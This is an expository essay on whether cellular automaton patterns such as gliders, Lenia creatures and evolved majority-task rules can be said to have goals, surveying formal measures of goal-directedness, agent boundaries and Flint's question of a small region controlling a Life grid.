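A further condition could rule out the lamp. Researchers working on the free energy principle, a theory of brains and other physical systems, derive a system's supposed beliefs from its actual surroundings. Virgo and colleagues leave open that a designer's intention, or what evolution selected for, might also decide between interpretations. All of these depend on facts beyond the workings of the machine itself. Biehl and Virgo also assume that someone has already decided where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which is a separate question for patterns on a grid.

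### How much a fit is worth

Finding an objective that fits a system's behaviour is no evidence that the system has an objective. Evidence for a claim has to be more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, and we can always find an objective that fits a deterministic system, whether or not the system has one. McGregor and colleagues see this as a challenge for anyone who hopes to recognise agents by checking whether their behaviour is optimal for something.

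Some ascriptions may still be better than others. Some curve will pass through any set of measurements, but astronomers still have good reason to think that planets move in ellipses. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework identifies which ascriptions are consistent but can't rank them. They call this a crucial omission, because Dennett's point was that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. They doubt that it would often be useful to explain a real agent's behaviour by saying that it believes it must do exactly what it does. The framework also can't distinguish between believing that a jar holds seven biscuits and believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, though a person could believe one without the other.

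They suspect that the solution lies in the limits of real agents, such as limited memory. Their example is a driver who must leave a motorway at the second of many identical exits but can't remember whether he has passed any. If he leaves at each exit with probability *p*, he succeeds with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest, at one in four, when he decides by tossing a fair coin. Always leaving and never leaving both fail. A random policy is therefore uniquely best among drivers with no memory, although the theorem shows that it can't be uniquely best among all policies.

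The framework also gives the observer the whole policy in advance, which hides a practical difference between goals. Only someone who already knows what a rule 30 cell does in all eight cases can write down its trivial goal. Someone who had seen only seven could not fill in the eighth. A person who has watched the chess player in Life for a few games can guess that its goal is to win, and use that guess to predict its move in a position that has never come up. Because the prediction could be wrong, it is evidence for the goal if it turns out to be right.

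## Measuring whether a goal description predicts better than a rule

McGregor and colleagues' theorem supplies a goal for every deterministic system, but it doesn't show which of these goals are worth ascribing. Two other groups have tried to calculate this, starting from Dennett's idea that we may ascribe a goal when it helps us predict. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares how well a goal and a table of responses account for what a system did. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random guessing does. For a single automaton cell, a goal can easily pass one of these tests and offer no advantage on the other.

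### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues call a system a *device* when we describe it by how it responds to each input, and an *agent* when we describe it by what it is trying to achieve and work out its actions from that. Any system can be described both ways. We could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but we would still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws are the better description. AlphaGo contains a neural network that plays Go well by reacting to the board without looking ahead. Describing its mechanism would take a huge list of arbitrary-looking numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. A thermostat is a borderline case because the two descriptions are about equally long.

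The calculation does not look for the single best device or agent. The observer lists many possible devices, gives each a weight, and takes the weighted average of the probabilities that they give to the observed actions. Call this average *D*, and the corresponding average for a list of agents *A*. If agents and devices seemed equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives:

probability that the system is an agent = *A* ÷ (*A* + *D*)

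Averaging over a list of devices penalises flexible lists because the weights must sum to 1. A list with a device for every conceivable behaviour is sure to contain one that fits, but that device gets very little weight.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right in a walled grid with four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). A device chooses its next move from a table, using its last move and what is in the square ahead (a wall, empty space or one of the balloons). This makes 4 × 6 = 24 situations and 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible tables. One of these tables makes the triangle follow walls by going straight until there is a wall ahead and then turning. An agent has one of the four balloons as its goal and usually takes a best step towards it, with an unknown error rate.

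The middle columns of this table show how badly each average predicted the path (minus the natural logarithm of *D* or *A*), so lower numbers are better:

| What the triangle did | Devices | Agents | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 0.00 |
| followed the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | 0.00 |
| went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 1.00 |
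| reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | 1.00 |
| headed for magenta, then switched to green | 64.49 | 30.30 | 1.00 |
| made 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

A system can be quite inefficient and still count as an agent. The triangle took nearly twice as long as necessary to reach the blue balloon, but the balloon was hard enough to reach that few tables of reactions would have got the triangle there.

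The random path shows a weakness in the calculation, which allows only two possibilities, device or agent. Guessing each of the four directions with equal probability would have scored 100 × ln 4 = 138.6, better than either average. The calculation still gives a 92 per cent probability that the triangle is a device, because the agents scored slightly worse.

### How the prior can decide the verdict

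The triangle that switched balloons counts as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues let agents change goals. With fixed goals, the agents' score on that path is 92.14, and the devices score better. The agent description of the wall follower might also have scored better with a different list of goals. All four goals on the list were balloons, so the calculation didn't test whether the wall follower wants to avoid walls. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge the temptation to say that it does, but find this less appealing beside such a simple rule.

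Applying the same formulas to one automaton cell shows how much the list matters. Suppose we observe the cell 80 times, ten times in each of the eight possible neighbourhoods, and it always obeys its rule. The devices include every way of responding to each neighbourhood, reliable or not. The only goal on the list is to match the majority colour, the one shared by at least two of the left, middle and right cells. Rule 232 always does this. Rule 30 does it in only two of the eight neighbourhoods, 011 and 000.

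| Goals on the list | A cell under rule 232 | A cell under rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| match the majority | agent, by 2.6 million to 1 | device, by 1.3 trillion to 1 |
| "do what rule *n* prescribes", for each of the 256 rules | agent, by about 20,000 to 1 | agent, by about 20,000 to 1 |

The cells behave identically in all these calculations. With the second list, which contains the trivial goals from the last section, all 256 rules are classified as agents. This happens because an agent here has a single error rate, while a device can have a different one in each neighbourhood. If we give devices a single error rate too, the agent and device lists contain the same 256 behaviours, and the probability of an agent is exactly one half.

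Orseau and colleagues also consider weighting explanations by length, so that each extra bit halves the weight. But a program that plans towards a goal is itself a device, so any agent can be rewritten as a device by adding the same planning program to its description. If that program is *c* bits long, the odds in favour of an agent can never rise much above 2*ᶜ* to 1, however long we watch. The value of *c* depends on the programming language.

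They could avoid this by also penalising devices for computing time, including time spent planning. But agents' planning carries no such penalty, so almost everything may then look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by counting each bit of the goal's description twice. Suppose a goal takes 20 bits to describe, the best device takes 30, and both predict perfectly. The odds favour the agent by about 1,000 to 1 before the correction, and the device by about 1,000 to 1 after it. We can't determine from the system's behaviour whether to apply the correction.

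Orseau and colleagues call their result a subjective probability, and say the prior could reflect an observer's background knowledge and computing power. This is consistent with Dennett's story of Jones and Brown, who had different uses for a quick, rough pattern and a slow, accurate one. Two careful observers with different priors can therefore watch the same cell forever and still disagree about whether it is an agent.

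### How much better than guessing?

MacDermott and colleagues compare a goal with chance instead of with a list of devices. In their example, a mouse is in the middle of a small grid, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse sees the cheese and goes left or right. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1.

Working out what this goal predicts requires a model of a mouse that wants cheese but may be bad at getting it. For each level of success, the model uses the most random behaviour that achieves it, which adds as few assumptions as possible beyond the goal. If the mouse makes only one decision, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(β × utility), where β measures how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. The mouse chooses at random when β is zero, always goes for the cheese when β is infinite, and tends to avoid the cheese when β is negative.

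The score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* or MEG, uses whichever β predicts best:

MEG = average of [ln(probability the model gives to the action taken) − ln(1 ÷ number of possible actions)]

Suppose the mouse goes for the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best β is ln 2, which makes the two weights 2 and ½, or odds of four to one. The model's average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln ½ = −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes for the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

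MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one, which accumulates over repeated trials. After ten trials, the odds against random movement are 1,024 to 1 for the perfect mouse and typically about seven to one for the 80 per cent mouse.

A system scores zero for any outcome it cannot affect. If every policy achieves the same result, the most random policy that achieves it is to choose actions at random, so the goal predicts those actions no better than guessing. For example, a cell can influence only itself and its two neighbours at the next step, so it scores zero for the next colour of a cell ten places away. A system also scores zero for a constant reward, such as one that is always zero, because its actions cannot change the reward.

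### Scores for single cells

Now let the goal be "match the majority of the neighbourhood", with all eight neighbourhoods equally likely. A cell that matches in a fraction *p* of them scores *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) + ln 2. For rule 30, *p* is one quarter, so the score is −0.56 + 0.69 = 0.13. Here are six rules:

| Rule | Matches the majority | MEG | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 232 (take the majority colour) | 8 of 8 | 0.69 | towards |
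| 204 (never change colour) | 6 of 8 | 0.13 | towards |
| 254 (turn black if any of the three is black) | 5 of 8 | 0.03 | towards |
| 90 (left XOR right) | 4 of 8 | 0 | neither |
| 30 | 2 of 8 | 0.13 | away |
| 23 (take the minority colour) | 0 of 8 | 0.69 | away |

MEG is the same whether a system pursues a goal or avoids it, so a cell that always avoids the majority scores as high as one that always matches it. MacDermott and colleagues mention making the score negative for anything that does worse than chance, which would give rule 30 a score of −0.13.

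Rule 204 scores as far in favour of majorities as rule 30 scores against them, yet its cells never change colour. They match the majority in six cases out of eight only because a cell's own colour counts towards it. It would therefore be odd to conclude from rule 30's score that it dislikes majorities.

The goal of matching the majority predicts Rule 232 perfectly, so it gets the highest possible MEG score. But the rule's table has only eight entries, and "it wants to match the majority" is no shorter than "it takes the majority colour" and predicts nothing more. MEG compares the goal with a cell that changes colour at random, so a high score doesn't mean that the goal predicts better than the rule or is a shorter description.

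The essay *Goals and short descriptions* points out that most lookup tables can't be compressed, whereas a policy trained on a reward has a much shorter description. A short description isn't enough to establish a goal, since "always turn white" is shorter still. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) describes a measure by Vanessa Kosoy, which is the length of the shortest program that achieves a goal at least as well as the system does, minus the length of the goal's description. On this measure rule 232 would score close to zero. A chess program might also score less than we would expect, because a short program could play perfect chess by searching every possible game, if it had enough time. A measure based only on length leaves out the saving in work that made the chess description so useful in Life.

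Xu and Rivera's own measure doesn't require choosing a particular goal. It compares how likely a policy is to result from picking a random reward and solving for its best policy with how likely it is to result from picking every action at random. They trained classifiers to estimate this ratio, and in small artificial worlds the classifiers rated policies that tend to stay put as less goal-directed. But when they changed 70 to 80 actions in each policy for a taxi-driving game so that the taxi got stuck in loops, the ratings barely changed, which they count as evidence against their classifiers.

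### Changing the score without changing the rule

Rule 30 scored 0.13 because we made all the neighbourhoods equally likely. On an all-white ring, every cell stays white, so it always matches the majority in its neighbourhood and the rule scores 0.69. Rule 30 also leaves a ring of alternating black and white cells unchanged, but there every cell always differs from its majority, and the rule scores 0.69 in the other direction. The score therefore depends on the starting pattern as well as the rule. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they lead to different situations.

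The choice of outcome matters just as much. We recorded only whether the cell matched its majority. If we had recorded its neighbourhood and its new colour, "do what rule 30 prescribes" would have been a possible goal, and rule 30 would have scored 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues avoid such trivial results by measuring outcomes that do not include the system's own actions. This is hard to do for a cell, because all it does in one step is take a colour.

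Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that problems like these can't be fixed. In their view, such a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system, so nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

Several of their examples change the mouse's world. If the grid has no cheese, every behaviour is equally good at getting cheese. If a stone replaces the mouse, the stone has no choices to make. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every choice is optimal. MEG is zero in all three cases, provided we count both routes into the black hole as the same outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard object that every possible behaviour then gets the same score, and that we choose whether to count the routes as one outcome.

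The first objection seems weak to me. A mouse that falls into a black hole may have wanted to, but if it would have fallen in anyway, the fall is not evidence of what it wanted, so a score of zero is correct. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence for a goal does not show that the goal is absent.

Their argument about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. As with the plankton, the mouse's behaviour so far fits several goals: getting this piece of cheese, getting any cheese, or just ending its hunger.

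One of MacDermott and colleagues' experiments illustrates the difficulty. An agent had to cross a windy grid to a goal region without being blown over a cliff. When they widened the region from one square to three, the score for the true goal fell from 37.8 to 16.8, because more policies now did well and reaching the region was weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. But when an algorithm searched for the best-fitting goal, that goal's score stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal containing only those squares fitted its behaviour better than the wider goal it was actually pursuing.

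Rajcic and Søgaard also put two mice in the grid. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to decide whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the other may be reasoning about it in the same way. MEG models a single decision-maker in an environment that doesn't reason about it, and methods that handle several decision-makers quickly become too slow. This is less of a problem for automata, because each cell's colour depends only on colours from the previous step.

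They don't think looking inside a system solves the problem, because the same goal can have many different mechanisms. A mouse may be searching for cheese even if it only keeps track of something yellow. To test this, they trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that goals have no unique signature in the weights, though they admit that the program may not have been good enough to find one.

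I think Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the score describes a relation between a system and a way of modelling it, but a relation can still be objective. A car's speed depends on what we measure it against, but everyone who measures it against the road gets the same answer. Once we have fixed the goal, the outcomes and the inputs, rule 30 scores 0.13 no matter who calculates it. Their argument works against anyone who treats the score as a detector of intrinsic goals, but it is much weaker against as-if goals, which Dennett always tied to a strategy of prediction. They concede that the measures may be useful, and ask researchers to state their assumptions and use the measures only where those assumptions hold.

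*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) takes a similar position on agency in general. It argues that we need a further principle to rule out trivial goals, such as preferring simple goals or asking whether the description is useful, and that whether a system counts as an agent depends on which principle we choose.

### Tests that use more than past behaviour

One response is to combine behaviour with evidence from inside the model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate grids to reach a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and got through every time. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. Its moves alone don't show whether the key was one of its goals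 or it had misinterpreted the task.

Arghal and colleagues then trained small programs to read the model's internal activity. These programs recovered a rough map of the grid, including approximate positions for the model and the goal, and the model's moves broadly agreed with this map. If a move is wrong on the real grid but right on the internal map, it looks like a mistake about the grid rather than a sign of a different goal. This gives an observer some help with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of separating a system's goal from how badly the system pursues it. But the researchers still had to decide what to look for, and they knew the goal in advance because they had set it.

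Another response is to change the system's world and see whether its behaviour adapts. The definition of an agent in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) requires it to choose a best policy for its utility whatever the rest of its world is like. A *non-trivial* agent must also behave differently in at least some of those worlds.

Rule 232 fails this test. Suppose a gadget reversed the cell's colour after each update. To keep matching the majority, the cell would have to choose the minority colour, but its table is fixed, so it would never match. Its MEG would still be 0.69, but in the opposite direction. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that applying their measure to altered worlds might similarly separate real goals from accidental ones.

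Jørgensen and colleagues are mainly interested in whether a group can be an agent. They simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens, who voted on how much their country should pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent with its own utility. A neural network learned how changes in the citizens' preferences should alter the countries' utilities. The baseline prediction was that pollution would stay at its original level (or its average level, if the voting method was random).

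| How each country decides | Error, countries as agents | Error, no change |
|---|---|---|
| voters pay for the effect of their vote on others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| the median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| one citizen, picked at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Treating a country as an agent removed about nine tenths or more of the error with either of the first two methods. When a random citizen decided, treating the country as an agent gave worse predictions than assuming that nothing would change.

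## Which part of the grid could have an objective

In the pollution experiment, each country came with a list of its citizens, but an automaton has no list of which cells belong together. Its rule and starting configuration determine the whole run, and nothing enters or leaves the grid. Most definitions of a goal, however, require a system that takes in inputs, produces outputs and can affect a world outside itself. A policy gives an output for each history of inputs, and MEG scores a system by how its actions affect something else. To apply either idea to a grid, an observer has to choose some of the cells as the system and treat the rest as its surroundings.

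Different choices of system can give different answers. Suppose a ring of 100 cells under rule 254 has one black cell, and we watch ten white cells on the far side. Black spreads from both directions until it covers them. If the system is the whole ring, it turned itself black. But if the system is only the ten cells, their neighbours turned them black, since they would have stayed white on their own.

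### Drawing a boundary

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* makes this a general claim. In the account it uses, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and pursues that goal by adjusting its actions to what it encounters. Abel and colleagues argue that establishing any of these four things requires first making a choice that the system doesn't determine. They call a full set of such choices a *reference frame*.

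The physicist Niels Bohr noted that a stick can count as part of the person holding it or part of the world, depending on the activity. A learning program's random number generator can likewise count as inside or outside the program, and this choice can change which policy is optimal. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables we use to describe causes. One method for finding agents in causal models may find an agent with one set of variables and none with another.

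Adaptivity is just as hard to define. Every automaton cell always gives the same output for the same input. Like any such system, it adapts in the sense that its output varies with its input, but not in the sense of changing its table of responses.

The argument is philosophical, without a formal proof, and its claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary seems too strong. We could draw a boundary around the left half of a glider, or around a glider and a block 50 cells away, but we would predict better with a boundary around just the glider. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest, following Dennett, that we might choose frames by how well they help us predict or explain.

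Another difficulty is that a deterministic grid has only one future, so it isn't obvious what it means to ask what a pattern would do elsewhere. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* addresses this by running the same pattern in different surroundings, as it did with the eater, but somebody still has to choose the pattern.

### What a glider can survive

In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, Beer (2014) defines a glider as its five live cells plus the dead cells that touch them, 22 cells in all, because the live cells would behave differently if some of the cells around them were live. A glider has two basic shapes, a wedge (ticks 0 and 2 in the earlier picture) and a rocket (ticks 1 and 3). Each shape has two mirror-image forms and can face four ways, which gives 16 configurations. The glider survives a tick if it turns into any of these, so we can follow it even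 though its cells change.

Another 24 cells surround the glider, which gives 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 possible immediate surroundings. Beer tried all of them on both shapes, with the rest of the grid empty:

| Result after one tick | Wedge | Rocket |
|---|---|---|
| glider survives | 72,440 (0.43%) | 22,496 (0.13%) |
| of these: it changes as it would on an empty grid | 8,320 | 15,456 |
| it turns back the way it came | 43,008 | 0 |
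| it changes in some other way | 21,112 | 7,040 |

These figures are further evidence that a glider isn't trying to go down and to the right. Most of the surroundings that a wedge survives reverse its direction, and once a glider is clear of debris, it keeps whatever heading it has.

A glider that survives one tick may not survive the next, because the live cells around it also keep changing. Of the 72,440 surroundings that a wedge survives for one tick, only 4,458 leave a glider after two ticks, 2,362 after five and 2,241 after more than ten. Beer calls the survivable surroundings "good" for the glider and the rest "bad". Whether staying in existence can give anything a goal is a separate question.

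Researchers who model living things often impose their own criterion for death, such as a chemical falling below a set level. *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, 2024) instead derives the limits of a glider's survival from how the glider works. The paper treats each application of Life's rule to a cell and its eight neighbours as a process, and links two processes when the result of one is a condition for the other. A glider's network has 352 processes and 5,912 links. Apart from 32 processes for cells that the glider leaves behind, the network is closed, meaning that its processes keep producing the conditions for one another.

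This network determines which surroundings a glider can survive. When the three researchers let the next ring of 32 cells vary as well, only about 0.13 per cent of the configurations with a glider in the middle still had a glider one tick later.

Beer and colleagues admit that the result still depends partly on the observer. They count a glider as dead after any disruption, and the glider's limits would change if they allowed it to re-form immediately afterwards. By their standard, the eater in the earlier picture dies at tick 2, when it loses its corner, even though all seven of its cells are live again one tick later.

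### Parts that make each other likely

Beer started with a pattern that people had already noticed. In *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation*, Biehl, Ikegami and Polani (2016) instead want a criterion that could pick out individuals in any such system, and they give three reasons why this is hard. An organism replaces its material, so we would lose it if we followed the same particles. It also moves, as a glider does, so we would lose it if we watched the same region. And if the world had started differently, the organism might have been somewhere else or done something else, so no fixed list of cells and times describes it in every possible run.

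Their candidates are *spatiotemporal patterns*, each of which specifies the states of certain cells at certain times. A glider's whole path can be one such pattern. The idea is that every part of an individual should make the rest of it more probable. To test a pattern *x*, we divide it into parts *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, and calculate:

integration = log₂ [*p*(*x*) ÷ (*p*(*x*₁) × *p*(*x*₂) × …)]

Here *p* is the probability that a pattern or part occurs, given how likely each starting configuration is. The pattern is integrated only if the result is above zero for every way of dividing it.

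Under rule 204, cells never change colour. If coin tosses decide the starting colours, the probability that a particular cell is black at both step 0 and step 1 is ½. The probability that it is black at each step, taken separately, is also ½, and these multiply to ½ × ½ = ¼. The ratio of ½ to ¼ is 2, so the integration is log₂ 2 = 1 bit, and the cell's history counts as one thing. A larger pattern that includes a neighbour that is also black at both steps has probability ¼. Dividing it into the two cells' histories gives ½ × ½ = ¼ too, so the integration is zero and the cells count as two separate things.

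The result depends on the starting probabilities, which somebody has to choose. If a single coin toss decides the colour of both neighbours, the larger pattern has probability ½, and every way of dividing it gives at least one bit. The two cells then count as one individual, although the rule hasn't changed. The test is also hard to carry out, because nine cells followed for two ticks make 18 items, which can be divided in about 682 billion ways.

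We could list every individual in a grid and still not know which of them have goals. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, notes that soap bubbles also have parts that make each other more probable. The thesis defines action and perception for individuals in a grid, but leaves open what it would mean for them to pursue a goal.

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) specifies the goal directly. It describes a hypothetical agent in the Game of Life that starts as a square of cells containing a critical pattern, called the agent's "heart". The agent's utility is 1 on each tick when the heart keeps its pattern and 0 otherwise. Gliders from outside may destroy the heart, so the best starting square is the one whose heart lasts longest on average. If the square is large enough, the best design may have to learn about its surroundings and avoid the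 gliders.

The utility function need not be represented anywhere in the square. The boundary between the agent and its surroundings may soon blur, but we can still score the agent by checking only its heart. The goal, however, comes from whoever wrote the utility function. Orseau and Ring mention that the function could instead reward the number of live cells in the whole grid, which might give the same square a very different score. A lone block on an empty grid does nothing, yet it would score perfectly if we named the block as its heart. Biehl and colleagues accept only accounts of agents that rely on intrinsic properties of the system, and a heart picked from outside is not intrinsic.

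### Patterns that get past obstacles

Gliders are too fragile for us to learn much from them about how a pattern might respond to an obstacle. In *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search*, Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2025) looked for sturdier patterns in Lenia, a family of cellular automata whose cells can have any value from 0 to 1. At each step, a cell combines the values around it into weighted sums, converts these into growth or decay, and adds the result to its own value. The researchers wanted patterns that form by themselves, hold together, and behave usefully in their surroundings. They placed obstacles on the grid that destroy any part of a pattern that enters them. A pattern can detect an obstacle only when contact with it deforms the pattern.

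The search adjusts 132 numbers in the rule and a starting patch of 40 × 40 cells. Hamon and colleagues began each search with 40 random settings and then ran 120 rounds. In each round, the program picks a target position, usually a little further away than earlier patterns have reached, and takes the earlier setting that came closest to it. In four rounds out of five, it first makes some random changes to that setting. It then improves the setting by gradient descent, repeatedly making small changes that reduce the difference between the grid after 50 steps and a disc drawn at the target. Early targets are in open space, but later ones lie among eight obstacles whose positions change at random from run to run, so a setting that suits only one layout does badly.

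To test a setting, the researchers ran it for 2,000 steps with 24 obstacles, one of them directly in the pattern's path. They did this with 50 different layouts and counted how often a single pattern remained at the end, without having vanished, spread out of control or broken up. They also tried settings at random, using about as many simulation runs as the ten guided searches together, or roughly 117,000:

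| | Guided search | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| settings that produced a moving pattern | 486 | 30 |
| of these, survived more than 95% of layouts | 261 | 20 |

Nine of the ten guided searches found at least one pattern that passed the 95 per cent mark. Two thirds of the random search's moving patterns passed it, compared with just over half of the guided search's, so the guided search's main advantage was that it found many more moving patterns, and faster ones. Patterns trained on distant targets without obstacles were less sturdy, so training among obstacles did make a difference.

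Hamon and colleagues then tested the ten best patterns in conditions they had not met in training. The patterns survived almost every run with up to 48 obstacles, or with obstacles moving at moderate speed, though fast ones were more dangerous. They survived every run in which only a random selection of cells updated at each step. They also tolerated moderate noise and large changes of scale, although some died when shrunk to 0.15 of their original size. Several patterns could share a grid without merging.

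The tests don't show that these patterns are trying to get past the obstacles. The search used target positions, but the long test doesn't, so a pattern that bounced off an obstacle and went off in the wrong direction would still pass as long as it stayed in one piece. The researchers also measured speed, but that doesn't show whether a pattern gets back on course either.

The tests do show that the patterns restore their shape. Hamon and colleagues suggest that this shape is a strong attractor, since many altered starting patches develop into it. Keeping the shape is therefore an objective if an objective is just a condition that the behaviour reliably brings about, though a marble settling at the bottom of a bowl has an objective in that sense too. The patterns' robustness also seems to be enough to explain their detours. An obstacle removes part of the pattern, the pattern regrows unevenly,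 and the uneven growth changes its direction. Cutting away part of a pattern by hand also changes its direction, even when there is no obstacle.

Another experiment comes closer to showing an aim. The researchers added a rule that made a movable disc attract the pattern, so they could lead it around the grid by moving the disc. The pattern still coped with obstacles, and it returned to its usual behaviour when they took the disc away. The disc's position works like a target that someone can change without altering the pattern. But the researchers found the rule by trying many at random and keeping one that produced attraction, and attraction alone doesn't show an aim, since iron filings follow a magnet without having one. A better test would be to put a long wall between the pattern and the disc. If the pattern regularly moved away from the disc to get round the wall and then came back towards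 it, attraction and regrowth alone would be a less convincing explanation.

### Could a small region control the whole grid?

The Lenia patterns affect little beyond their own neighbourhood. Flint (2021), in *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*, asks whether a small region could determine what happens across a vast grid. Suppose someone chooses the starting state of every cell in one corner, which makes up less than a trillionth of the area, and the rest are set at random. Flint asks whether they could choose the corner so that the whole grid looks roughly like a smiley face after a very long time. The corner needs a boundary only at the start. Its contents can then spread or mix with the rest, because success depends only on how the grid ends up.

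No corner could succeed in every case. If the opposite corner contained the same pattern turned through 180 degrees, and the rest of the grid were empty, the grid would always keep that symmetry and never show a smiley face. The surroundings might also contain, by chance, a pattern that draws a frown. Flint therefore asks only for success in at least 99 per cent of surroundings.

In the comments on Flint's essay, Oscar Cunningham expects the random region to settle quickly into "ash", a scattering of small patterns that stay still or repeat. Capable rivals are very unlikely. A given pattern of *n* cells has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of appearing at any particular place. On a grid of 10⁶⁰ by 10⁶⁰ cells, we should therefore expect to find a given pattern by chance only if it has at most about 399 cells (log₂ 10¹²⁰). That is roughly a 20 by 20 square, which is almost certainly too small to do anything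 clever.

Clearing the ash away is the hard part, because a single stray cell can wreck most machines in Life. Cunningham tried to carve a path by firing gliders along 20 adjacent lanes, but this did not work. Dave Greene later reported that progress by Life enthusiasts had made a clearing machine look much more likely, though they had not yet fully established that one would work.

Flint hypothesises that any pattern with this much control would need perception, thought and action that we would recognise as artificial intelligence. A commenter called itaibn0 disagrees, arguing that ash is much the same everywhere, so a single fixed procedure might clear all of it. Carrying out that procedure might take very little intelligence, even if inventing it took a great deal. Flint replied that matter in our universe is also spread fairly evenly, yet a small device that could rearrange the universe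 would seem to need something like an AI. itaibn0 answered that the universe is even only at the largest scales, and that at smaller scales a device would have to deal with things as different as stars, planets and raindrops.

Life may also be easier to control than our universe because its rule is not reversible. Different configurations can turn into the same one, so a machine can erase disorder. The known laws of physics are generally taken to be reversible, and Paul Christiano points out in the same discussion that the task would be impossible on average under reversible laws. It could succeed only with favourable surroundings, such as mostly empty space. So a machine that worked in Life would not show that a similar one could work in our universe.

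It would show that a small part of a grid can reliably bring about a particular condition far beyond its own edges, which no glider or Lenia pattern has done. If changing a few cells in the corner produced a frown instead, we could also say that the corner contained the target, because the rule would be the same. We could not conclude that the machine had anything at stake, and if itaibn0 is right, it might not be intelligent. If no such corner exists, Life's patterns may be too fragile to control random surroundings, though the chess player could still play well on a quiet grid.

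## Automata that were designed, evolved or trained for a task

Nobody knows whether a corner like Flint's exists, but people have made many smaller automata to do a particular job. In these cases there was an objective, because somebody wrote it down before the automaton existed. It is less clear whether the finished automaton also has that objective, or only the people and the search procedure that produced it do.

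### Which colour is in the majority?

The best-studied task is to turn a ring of cells all black if more than half of them started black, and all white if more than half started white. This is trivial for a program that can count the whole ring. It is harder for a cellular automaton because each cell's next colour depends only on the cells in its neighbourhood, while the correct final colour depends on the whole ring.

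In *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*, Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das first tried a rule in which each cell copies the majority among itself and the three cells on either side. Small patches soon become solid, but the borders between black and white patches then stay fixed. Every cell matches its local majority, as under rule 232, but the rule produced the correct answer for the whole ring in none of 10,000 tests on random rings of 149 cells.

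A rule for seven-cell neighbourhoods is a table of 128 entries, so there are 2¹²⁸ rules, about 3 × 10³⁸. The researchers searched them with a genetic algorithm that began with 100 random tables. In each generation it ran every table on 100 new starting rings and scored it by how many ended in the right colour within 298 steps. It kept the 20 best tables unchanged. To make the other 80, it joined the first part of one of these tables to the rest of another, then flipped each entry with probability 0.016, or about two entries per table. After 100 generations, the researchers tested the best rules on 10,000 rings coloured by coin tosses, which are harder than the training rings because nearly all are close to an even split.

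They did this 300 times. In 11 runs the best rule simply turned almost every ring the same colour, which is right half the time. In 280 runs it looked for a solid block. One such rule turns the ring white unless it contains at least seven black cells in a row, in which case the block grows until everything is black. The other nine runs produced rules that send signals along the ring. Here is how often a typical rule of each kind was right, with two of the signalling rules:

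| Rule | 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| always the same colour | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| expands blocks of seven black cells | 64.3% | 51.3% | 50.2% |
| best signalling rule | 77.5% | 74.0% | 72.8% |
| another signalling rule | 76.6% | 68.7% | 64.1% |

The block rule fails on long rings because nearly all of them contain seven black cells in a row, whichever colour is in the majority. If coin tosses decide the colours, a ring of 149 cells has about a 45 per cent chance of containing such a block, and a small majority of black cells raises that chance noticeably. The block was a useful sign of a black majority on the rings used for selection, where rules of this kind typically scored about 90 per cent. On a ring of 999 cells, the chance of a block is about 98 per cent whichever colour is ahead, so the rule turns nearly every ring black.

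### Signals made of boundaries

Under the best signalling rule, the ring soon settles into black, white and chequered regions. A border with black on its left and white on its right does not move. Where white is on the left and black on the right, a chequered region opens between them and spreads into both at one cell per step. The researchers call these borders *particles*.

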